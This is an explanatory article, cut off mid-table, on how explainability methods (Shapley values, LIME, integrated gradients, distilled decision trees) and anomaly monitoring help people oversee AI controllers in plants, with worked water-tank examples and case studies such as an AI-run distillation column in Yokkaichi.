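# Explainable AI and continuous anomaly monitoring as oversight tools for AI in operational technology

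## What are explainability and continuous monitoring asked to do in a plant that uses AI?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment and processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid, or the valves of a refinery. Engineers distinguish it from information technology (IT), the office computers that store and send data. The distinction matters because a wrong output in OT can open a valve or stop a fan while people are standing next to it.

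Plant owners have begun to use AI models to help run their plants, and the people who remain responsible need a way to oversee the models. Explainability means that a person can get a readable account of why a model gave a particular output. Continuous monitoring means that software, called an anomaly detector, checks a stream of measurements day and night and raises an alarm when they depart from normal. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) recommend both in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Seven other government agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also signed it.

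### A tank, a pump and their computers

In a hypothetical water system, a pump fills a tank that supplies a town. The water normally stands at 2.0 m. A high alarm sounds at 2.5 m and the tank overflows at 3.0 m, so an operator who hears the alarm has a margin of half a metre.

A sensor measures the level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors, takes in the measurement and adjusts the pump. Its job is to hold the level at a target value, the setpoint, here 2.0 m. Conventional plants commonly do this with a formula that engineers call PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

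pump speed = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the gap between the setpoint and the measured level, and engineers set the three K values when they tune the loop. If the level drops to 1.8 m, e is 0.2 m, and with a Kp of 100 percentage points per metre the first term contributes 20 points of pump speed. An engineer can explain that result from the formula, without a special tool, and check it by hand.

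The supervisory system sits above the PLC and provides the screens operators use to follow the process, change setpoints and acknowledge alarms. Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On a tank of dangerous liquid, it would have its own level sensor and would cut power to the pump before the liquid reached the rim, whatever speed the PLC had set.

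The usual way to describe a plant's devices and networks is the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model to show where plants already use AI or might use it.

| Purdue level | What it holds | In the tank example | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump | Source of data for training models |
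| 1, local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that drives the pump | Small pre-trained models, for instance for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2, local supervisory | Operators' screens and the software behind them | The screen that shows the 2.5 m alarm | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Production management, databases of past measurements | Years of level and pump records | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
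| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business networks | Electricity contracts, budgets | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of combined OT and IT data |

### How close the AI sits to the valve

Predictive maintenance is the least intrusive use of AI. A model estimates from vibration or temperature data when a bearing will fail, and nothing in the process changes until someone books the repair. An AI adviser is closer to controlling the process because it recommends actions to the operator. In July 2026, the automation company Emerson (2026) announced five such agents for power and water plants. One ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once, and another looks for the root cause of equipment trouble. Emerson says operators always keep command.

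The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three ways to use AI in process control. The AI may suggest a setpoint to a person, enter the setpoint itself and leave a conventional controller to reach it, or set the valve opening or pump speed directly, without a setpoint. The difference matters to anyone who has to explain what happened. If an AI enters a setpoint of 2.1 m, the PID formula still determines the pump's speed, so an engineer can follow that part of the decision by hand, which isn't possible when the AI sets the speed itself.

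In the tank example, the AI sets the pump's speed using the tank level, a forecast of the town's demand, and the price of electricity. The waterworks can then pump at night, when power is cheap, and have the tank ready before breakfast. The alarm and the rim stay where they were. But if the pump runs at 90% at three in the morning, the operator can no longer consult a line of arithmetic to find out why.

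In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that manufacturers, grid operators and others are now moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that pressure from boards and investors leaves less time for testing. Robert M. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for OT, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but his word is not the only evidence that AI has reached the control loop.

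### Yokkaichi: an AI that works the valves

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Operators had to hold the liquid in the column at the right level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as they could, and a sudden change in the weather could upset the balance. Neither PID control nor advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to feed setpoints to PID loops, had solved the problem, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article recounts a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

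Yokogawa and JSR gave control of the two valves to a reinforcement-learning model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, said in the announcement by Yokogawa (2023) that reward design is the key to the method. If the reward for the tank added a lot for cheap electricity and subtracted little for high water, for example, a model would learn to run the tank close to the rim.

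According to Yokogawa, engineers trained the model on a simulator of the plant, not on the real column, and then compared its behaviour with past operating data and with live data. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, according to Sakura, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system themselves. After that, the team let the model control the valves directly. It did so for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

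Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP but does not specify who receives the explanation or how. Sakura's account, as reported by Control Global, gives more detail. Before the model had control, engineers returned it to training when they found a behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. Once it had control, the team relied on rule-based limits to the AI's orders, the existing alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold), and the operators' power to switch the AI off. It is hard to see how the team could have relied on explanations at that stage, because at the operators' old pace of four adjustments an hour, 840 hours contain 3,360 adjustments, too many for anyone to read an explanation of each.

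ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after a trial of almost a year in which outdoor temperatures ranged over about 40 °C. Yokogawa reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control and that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. By 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. The record is respectable, but all of it comes from the companies that built and bought the system, and it covers only two valves on one column. The comparison is with manual control because conventional automation had already failed at the task. The years without trouble are also weak evidence of how the AI would behave in a rare upset that did not occur in that time.

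In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were also directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Initial savings were 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. A year later, direct control became an ordinary product feature. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release in Japanese, announced a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions built in as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026.

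A French summary of that launch, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), adds two details relevant to oversight. They need some caution, because software wrote the text and no person read it before publication. The control model runs inside the field controller, which would put it at Level 1 of the Purdue model. A companion function estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays the weight of each input in its result. This display is a form of attribution, an explanation that scores each input's share in the output. The summary mentions nothing similar for the model that moves the valves.

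### What there is to explain, and what there is to watch

In a plant that uses AI, at least two easily confused kinds of output may need explaining: the AI's decisions and a detector's alarms, which usually come from a different model.

Suppose that at three in the morning the tank stands at 2.2 m and the AI runs the pump at 90%. An explanation of the decision might show that the AI chose this speed mainly because the electricity price was low. If an anomaly detector also raises an alarm, an explanation of the alarm might show that the level was rising faster than on any earlier night. With only the second explanation, however good it was, the operator would not know why the AI was running the pump so hard. Neither explanation establishes whether the tank will overflow.

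Monitoring divides too, according to what the software watches:

- **The process.** In the tank this means the level, the flow in and the flow out. The 2.5 m alarm is process monitoring in its simplest form.
- **The AI's inputs and outputs.** Here the monitor checks the level reading, the demand forecast and the price as they reach the model, and the speed that the model orders. A price stuck at zero would show up here, and so would an order that jumps between 20% and 100% every minute.
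- **The model's accuracy over time.** Suppose the AI also predicts the level an hour ahead. The difference between the level it predicted and the level that the sensor later shows is a residual. As the pump wears, each turn moves less water and the residuals grow over the months. Engineers call such a change drift: the plant or its data has moved away from what the model learned.

Monitoring the plant therefore differs from monitoring the AI, because either can have a fault while the other works normally. If a water main bursts, the water level falls and a process monitor should raise an alarm, but the AI does nothing wrong by speeding up the pump. If the price feed freezes at the night rate, the AI may pump through the most expensive hours while the water level stays in its normal range. A process monitor would miss this fault, which only a check on the AI's inputs would catch.

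Most of the evidence concerns detectors that watch a plant for faults and attacks. Lee, for instance, cites Dragos's finding that industrial organisations with comprehensive visibility of their OT detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. These are a vendor's figures, and well-monitored organisations are probably better run in other ways. The figures also concern intruders in a network, so they don't show whether the same tools would notice an AI that orders the wrong pump speed. Lee also notes that many organisations cannot reconstruct an incident afterwards because they never recorded the data. That point applies more directly to AI, since autonomous decisions add one more thing to reconstruct.

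### What the agencies recommend, and the question they leave open

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners define explainability much as above, as making the reasoning behind an individual AI decision understandable to users. They distinguish it from transparency, which means making the development and operation of the whole system open and accessible. A supplier could provide one without the other. For the tank, explainability would cover the reasoning behind the 90% at three in the morning, while transparency would cover the data and reward that shaped the model, who supplied it, and what the last update changed.

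On monitoring, the agencies ask owners to keep an inventory of AI components and the systems that rely on them, and to log the inputs and outputs of both. The log should record the AI under its own identity, so that an investigator can distinguish its commands from those of a person or another machine. Owners should also set safe operating bounds that reveal drift, security problems, and changes in the model that affect safety or performance. They should start with fixed thresholds and can add anomaly detection for subtler faults as they gain experience. The tank's 2.5 m alarm is a fixed threshold, while flagging a climb from 2.0 m to 2.3 m at an hour when the tank normally empties would be anomaly detection. The agencies' worked example is a model that recommends maintenance and can only read plant data, so it does not control the plant directly.

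The agencies are warier of AI that directly influences control, because problems with it can escalate before operators become aware of them. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, to build in points at which a person can intervene, and to keep conventional automation or manual control as a fallback. The Yokkaichi column fits this advice only in part. Operators could stop the AI, and the older safeguards remained, but nobody approved each valve movement. The agencies' Purdue table also doesn't include direct control by reinforcement learning among its example uses, although such control had been running in Japan for more than three years when they published the table.

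The agencies are blunter about large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They say AI such as these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". One reason they give is that the models can fabricate plausible but false information. They note elsewhere that developers usually build in randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A reinforcement-learning controller such as FKDPP is a different kind of system, but the warning rests on the wider premise that AI in general, which includes the tank's AI, may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

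CISA and ASD's ACSC are most cautious about explanation tools. They list lack of explainability among the risks of AI in OT because it makes errors harder to diagnose and lengthens recovery. To address this, they suggest that operators request clear documentation of how the AI reaches its outputs, and that owners explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible. But they also say that such tools are meant to help AI developers understand a model, and that "it is an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for OT environments". This suggests that owners may try explanation tools but have no official basis for relying on them.

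The agencies attach no comparable disclaimer to anomaly detection. They tell owners to learn how many false alarms and missed events to expect, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of true ones, but they do not ask whether detection is good enough for the job. It may be relevant that the contributors they thank include Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, all of which sell security monitoring. That does not make the advice wrong, but it means the case for detectors has to come from test results.

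All actions under the document are voluntary, and it does not override existing law. Owners cannot simply rely on a technical standard instead. The agencies say that current international AI standards broadly address IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

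## How is an AI decision in a plant explained?

An engineer who wants to know why an AI chose a pump speed can read the model if it is small enough. A neural network is a calculation with thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Nobody can usefully read it, so a second calculation has to describe what the first one did. The same methods work on an anomaly detector's alarms, but here they are used to explain an AI controller.

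Suppose the tank's AI computes the pump speed like this:

pump speed in % = 50 + 40 × (2.0 − level) + 0.5 × (demand − 100) − 0.2 × (price − 50), plus 5 when demand is above 120 and price is below 30

The level is in metres, the demand forecast is in cubic metres per hour, and the price is in euros per megawatt-hour. The baseline is ordinary conditions, with a level of 2.0, a demand of 100 and a price of 50, where every bracket is zero and the pump runs at 50%. One night the level is 2.2, the forecast is 140 and the price is 20. The three terms are then −8, +20 and +6, and the extra 5 points apply, so the pump runs at 73%.

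### Models that a person can read

The formula is a complete explanation. Each metre of water above 2.0 takes 40 points off the speed, each extra cubic metre of forecast demand adds half a point, and cheap power adds a little more. This part is a linear rule, meaning that each input counts in a fixed proportion. The extra 5 points come from a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests leading to an output, which checks whether demand is above 120 and, if so, whether the price is below 30. Such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed, because the explanation is the model itself.

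Models become harder to read as they grow. A person can always trace the tests that led to a tree's output, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people cannot work through a deep tree unaided. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish the effort of reproducing one decision from the effort of reading the whole model. A tree ten tests deep can have about a thousand endings. An operator who asks about tonight's pump speed only has to follow ten tests, but the engineer who approves the controller has to consider every ending. For that engineer, a small neural network may even be easier to read than a large tree.

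Now suppose the AI is a neural network that behaves exactly like the formula, but nobody at the waterworks has the formula. An explanation method has to recover what it can by running the network, and we can check its results against the formula.

### How Shapley values split the 73%

An attribution for this night has to divide the 23-point difference between the baseline's 50% and the night's 73% among the three inputs. One widely used method does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's joint gain among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed the method for AI models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called it SHAP.

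The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the speed changes at each switch. The order matters because the extra 5 points appear only once both demand and price have changed, so the calculation averages each input's effect over every possible order.

| Order of switching | Change from level | Change from demand | Change from price |
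|---|---|---|---|
| level, demand, price | −8 | +20 | +11 |
| level, price, demand | −8 | +25 | +6 |
| demand, level, price | −8 | +20 | +11 |
| demand, price, level | −8 | +20 | +11 |
| price, level, demand | −8 | +25 | +6 |
| price, demand, level | −8 | +25 | +6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −8 | +22.5 | +8.5 |

The general formula for the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

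Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs without i, |S| is the size of that group, and f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The factorial fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For demand, the possible groups S are no inputs, level alone, price alone, and level with price. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding demand changes the output by 20, 20, 25 and 25, so the weighted sum is 22.5.

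Whichever of demand and price changes second is credited with all 5 points, and each changes second in half of the orders, so each ends up with 2.5. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties: the shares sum to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The even split comes from rules like these, not from anything inside the AI, which has a single bonus that requires both conditions. An operator who sees +22.5 next to demand can't tell that 20 points come from demand alone and 2.5 are half of the shared bonus.

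The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline price were 20, an ordinary night rate, the starting speed would be 56% and the shares would be −8 for level, +25 for demand and 0 for price. Both sets of shares are correct, but the first explains why the pump runs faster than on an average day and the second why it runs faster than on an average night. If the display doesn't specify its baseline, the operator has to guess which comparison it shows.

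Three inputs have only 6 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Software for real models therefore estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

### Straight lines and gradients

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach, which they called LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The software makes random changes to the inputs, runs the AI on each altered case, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear rule. It looks for the simple model g that makes this sum smallest:

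Σ over all z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

f(z) is the AI's output for the altered case z, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the real case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g.

If the changes keep demand within 10 of that night's 140 and price within 5 of 20, every altered case gets the extra 5 points. The fit then returns −40 per metre, +0.5 per cubic metre per hour and −0.2 per euro, which does not show that the bonus exists. With wider changes, some cases fall below the threshold of 120. The line tilts to make up for the step, and demand appears to count for more than 0.5. The explanation therefore depends partly on the width the engineer chooses. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line may fit badly where the model bends sharply, and they suggest that the software estimate how well the line fits and show the user the result. Lundberg and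 Lee later found weights that make the same kind of fit return Shapley values.

For a neural network, software can also calculate the slopes directly. The slope of the output with respect to an input is called a gradient, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explained why a gradient at a single point can mislead. Suppose the demand forecast jumps to 220 and the pump reaches its maximum of 100%. One more cubic metre makes no difference, so the gradient for demand is zero, even though demand is the reason for the full speed. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the actual inputs:

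share of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x the actual inputs, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual inputs.

For the tank formula, integrated gradients gives −8, +20 and +6, a total of 18, although the speed rose by 23. The missing 5 points are the bonus, which switches on abruptly and so has no gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues guarantee a correct total only for models without such jumps, a condition that networks built from standard parts meet. A network would approximate the jump with a steep ramp, and integrated gradients would then credit all 5 points to price. This is because the bonus starts only when both thresholds are passed, and on the straight path demand passes 120 halfway along but price passes 30 only after two thirds. The shares would be −8, +20 and +11, compared with −8, +22.5 and +8.5 for Shapley values.

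Sundararajan and colleagues work through a similar disagreement and say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". But they have a practical objection to Shapley values. Switching inputs one at a time creates mixtures of baseline and actual values, and some of these may be unlike anything in the training data, so the AI's output for them may mean little. For example, in a town where power is always cheap when demand is low, the calculation would still run the AI on low demand at a high price.

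### What the shares reveal and what they leave out

Despite these differences, the methods agree that the forecast made the AI pump harder, cheap power added to that effect, and the high water level reduced it. The sign of each input's share is worth checking first. If the water level's share had been +8, the AI would have been pumping harder because the tank was fuller, and no engineer would accept that, even from a controller with a good record.

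Ribeiro and colleagues found an unacceptable dependence of this sort in a program that sorted online discussion messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those happened to be in the atheism group.

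An attribution doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Suppose the pump delivers 2 cubic metres per hour for each point of speed, and the town uses 90 cubic metres per hour instead of the forecast 140. At 73% the pump delivers 146, so the tank fills. The AI slows the pump as the water rises, but if the forecast stays at 140, the inflow doesn't fall to 90 until the water reaches 2.9 m, well past the high alarm and 10 cm below the rim. The shares for the original decision are −8, +22.5 and +8.5 whether the town uses 90 or 140. They also don't show whether 73% is safe, because that depends on the real outflow, the room left in the tank and the time an operator needs to react.

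*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of attribution to an AI controller for compressed air at a tool factory. Three 30 kW compressors, one with a fixed speed and two with variable speeds, supply a system that stores about 5 m³ of air. The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator set up from about two weeks of measurements. Depending on the version, the controller received a demand forecast for the next 5 to 25 seconds. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 120 random states and averaged gradients across 800. They also held the pressure fixed and fed the controller forecasts ranging from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor.

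Pressure was the most important input, usually followed by the nearest forecast value. The signs were also right, since low pressure pushed the compressors' output up and high pressure pushed it down. But SHAP and the gradients didn't always agree. In the version with a three-step forecast, SHAP ranked one compressor's current output above the nearest forecast value, while the gradients ranked it below.

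Bezold and colleagues conclude that the controller's behaviour is operationally safe and suitable for real-world deployment, but their evidence does not fully support this. The energy saving of about 4% comes from a single representative day of recorded factory data, and they leave uncertain forecasts to later work. The attributions show that the controller responds to pressure in the right direction, but not that it would respond strongly enough in an upset that nobody simulated.

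They also applied SHAP to a controller after only five rounds of training, and this time the output of one compressor ranked first, ahead of pressure. They take this to mean that explanations are informative only once a controller performs reasonably well. But if this controller really did rely more on the compressor's output than on pressure, the explanation was informative, because it would show an overseer that the controller was bad. Only a separate test of faithfulness could show which reading is correct.

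### What would have kept the pump at 50%?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions under the EU's data protection law, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

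In the tank example, the pump would have stayed at 50% if the demand forecast had been 104 instead of 140, if the price had been 110 instead of 20, or if the level had been 2.775 m instead of 2.2 m. A program that reports only the smallest of these changes needs a rule for comparing euros with metres.

The tank level is the most worrying input. With this forecast and price, the AI would not return the pump to 50% until the water was well above the 2.5 m high alarm, and it would still run the pump at 41% with the tank full. The level's Shapley value of −8 did not show this because it describes a tank at 2.2 m. The counterfactual revealed the fault because it covered conditions that had not yet occurred.

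An operator may also want to know what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. Answering that takes a simulator, because each action changes the conditions for the next. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-and-answer system built around a simulated plant with four connected water tanks. A reinforcement-learning controller sets the voltage of two pumps to hold the two lower tanks at their setpoints. The user types a question, and a language model chooses a method and puts the result into words. The system can attribute an action to the controller's inputs with a version of SHAP, or break down the action's expected rewards. It can also simulate alternatives, such as holding pump 1 at 2.5 V for a while, making the controller react more cautiously, or replacing it with a simple on-off controller.

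At one point in the simulation, the level in tank 1 moved away from its new setpoint before turning back. Kim and colleagues asked the system whether the opposite pump movements would have been better. Simulating those movements showed that they would have reduced the wrong-way movement in tank 1 but worsened a similar one in tank 2 and degraded control overall. An operator considering overriding an AI could use that kind of answer if the simulator is accurate.

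Kim and colleagues tested language models on 90 questions, and the best, GPT-4.1, chose the right method about 97% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone. They assessed the wording qualitatively, on a few examples, and didn't report a trial with plant operators.

### A tree that imitates the controller

Attributions and counterfactuals usually explain one decision at a time. For an overview of a whole controller, engineers can fit a decision tree that imitates it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, described a method called VIPER, which works as follows:

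1. The trained network controls a simulated plant, and the software records each state together with the action that the network chose.
2. The software fits a decision tree that predicts the action from the state.
3. The tree takes over the simulated plant. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, and for each of these the software records what the network would have done there.
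4. The software adds the new records to the old ones, gives more weight to states in which a wrong action is costly, and fits another tree.
5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 several times and keeps the best tree.

The weight of a state is V − min Q. V is the expected total future reward from that state, and min Q is the expected total if the network takes the worst available action first. In the tank, a wrong pump speed at 2.0 m is easy to correct, so the weight is small. At 2.9 m a wrong speed causes an overflow, so the weight is large, and the tree uses more of its limited number of tests to get the speed right near that level.

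VIPER's trees achieved perfect scores with fewer than 1,000 nodes in the video game Pong and in the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. Because a tree consists of explicit tests, software can also check its behaviour over a whole range of conditions instead of a sample. In a simplified version of Pong, such a check found a case in which a tree with a perfect score could still lose. Bastani and colleagues then lengthened the paddle slightly and proved that the tree would never lose.

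According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, VIPER works only when the controller chooses from a fixed list of actions, so the tank's pump would need set speeds, for instance in steps of 10%. Extracted trees also tend to be too complex for people to understand. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify them with small edits and run the controller again to measure how much each edit lowers performance. They report that on standard simulated control tasks, the trees became more readable while performance stayed high.

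*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) tests imitation on a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller has 219 possible actions and relieves overloaded lines by switching equipment between busbars, the conductors that connect lines inside a substation. The researchers recorded a neural network's actions in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a tree with 100 endings to them. Unlike in VIPER, they didn't let the tree take over to collect more data.

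The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test cases and one of its top three in 99.9%. Dmitruka and Freivalds then ran each controller through 100 simulated periods of about three weeks. The network kept the grid running to the end in 37 periods and the tree did so in 59, compared with 3 when no controller acted. They suggest that the tree outperformed the network it was trained to imitate partly because the network's training was incomplete.

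For oversight, it matters more that the two relied on different inputs. The network's choices depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree's mainly on which equipment was connected to which busbar. An engineer who left the network in charge and read the tree to understand it would get the wrong reasons for its choices. This problem disappears if the tree itself controls the grid, because the engineer is then reading the actual controller. But a readable controller can still do dangerous things. In one of the periods it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and Dmitruka and Freivalds say that a real deployment would need separate safety checks and a conservative fallback.

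### Should the controller be readable from the start?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that engineers should generally build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace that model. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and if it's wrong a tenth of the time, the user doesn't know which tenth. She also warned that an explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different inputs, much as the tree did on the simulated grid. When something goes wrong, engineers have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

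Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models must perform worse, at least for data with meaningful, well-organised inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Being able to interpret the results made a bigger difference, because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

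But her evidence is about prediction, such as which part of a grid will fail. A controller acts repeatedly, and small errors can build up, so the 1% may not apply to controllers. Kohler and colleagues tested the trade-off for controllers by fitting about 40,000 small models to neural networks that played video games or solved simulated control and robot tasks. In a simulated moon landing, the model could be made more readable up to a point without performing worse. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise between readability and score. But in Seaquest, a game with 180 input values, none of the small models reached the target score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good model could be. The study used running time and file size as proxies for readability, so it doesn't show how well people would understand the models.

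In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), a decision tree extracted from the learned controller managed the building's energy better than the existing control, but not as well as the learned controller itself. An owner with both results can see how much performance would be lost by choosing the more readable tree. The Yokkaichi companies' comparison with manual control doesn't show whether a learned but readable model could have run the two valves.

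As a middle course, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) keeps the operating recipes and simple linear controllers that chemical plants already use, and uses reinforcement learning only to choose the numbers in them. For the tank, the AI would tune the 40, the 0.5 and the 0.2, and the formula would still run the pump. Engineers could check the new numbers before loading them. However, the AI can only find strategies that the formula can express.

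For a controller with a handful of inputs, it therefore seems reasonable to build the readable version first and use a neural network only if it performs meaningfully better. With hundreds of inputs, a readable version may not exist. Buyers of finished products may not get to choose between the two either. Rudin considers the commercial incentive a major obstacle to readable models, because a company that charges for each prediction from a secret model could lose its profits if customers had a simple formula that worked as well.

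## Is the explanation true to what the AI did?

Anyone who buys an unreadable controller depends on explanations of it, so it matters whether those explanations are faithful to what the controller computed. An unfaithful explanation can sound convincing. Most operators would believe that the controller set the pump to 73% because forecast demand was high, even if it had ignored the forecast.

A neural network offers no formula to check its explanations against, so researchers test them indirectly.

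### Removing inputs, scrambling weights, planting causes

The usual test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. The tank's AI can't run without a price, so the test replaces the price with an uninformative value such as its average. Replacing that night's demand of 140 with the ordinary 100 lowers the pump speed from 73% to 48%. Replacing the price lowers it to 62%, and replacing the level raises it to 81%. These changes of 25, 11 and 8 points rank the inputs in the same order as their Shapley values of +22.5, +8.5 and −8.

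Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, used a version of this test called the degradation score. The software removes inputs one after another, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and averages the gap between the two outputs:

score = average over all steps of (output with the least important removed first − output with the most important removed first)

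In the tank example, removing demand, then price, then level gives speeds of 48%, 42% and 50%. Removing them in the reverse order gives 81%, 70% and 50%. The gaps are 33, 28 and 0, so the score is their average, about 20. An explanation that reversed the ranking would score about −20. The test depends only on the ranking. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divided the 5-point bonus differently, but both put demand first and level last, so they get the same score.

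Another test is to replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomizing the weights all at once or layer by layer. Their simplest example is a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradients are w₁ and w₂, so an explanation based on them has to change when the weights do. The explanations from some image methods did not change. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose explanations did not depend on what the model had learned. A control-room display that ranked inputs by their distance from normal would also fail this test, because it would give the same ranking for every controller, including one that ignores demand.

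*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against individual methods by showing that a sanity check's result depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the check. But passing doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since an explanation can change with the model's weights and still be wrong.

Researchers can also plant a cause and check whether the explanation identifies it. Baer and colleagues generated series of 150 time steps from random noise and hid a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend in each. They trained neural networks to tell two classes apart by the height or length of the hidden pattern, then scored the same attributions both by their overlap with the pattern and by the removal test. The two scores should agree, but their correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, where 0 means no relation and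 1 perfect agreement. Attributions overlapped better with the pattern for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of eight data sets, but they scored better on the removal test for the other class in six of eight.

However, the planted cause is an imperfect standard for faithfulness. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may recognise a level shift from its edge alone. An attribution that highlights only the edge would then be faithful but score badly. A planted pattern can also favour one method. Kim and Park (2026) warn in *GroupSegment-SHAP* that their synthetic test may favour their own method, because they built the patterns from the same kind of blocks that it looks for. A supplier who advertises faithful explanations should therefore have to name the test those explanations passed.

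### Compared with what?

The tank's shares changed when the baseline price went from 50 to 20. They change far more when the baseline is zero for every input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this zero baseline as common in software that uses gradients.

| Baseline | Speed at the baseline | Level | Demand | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
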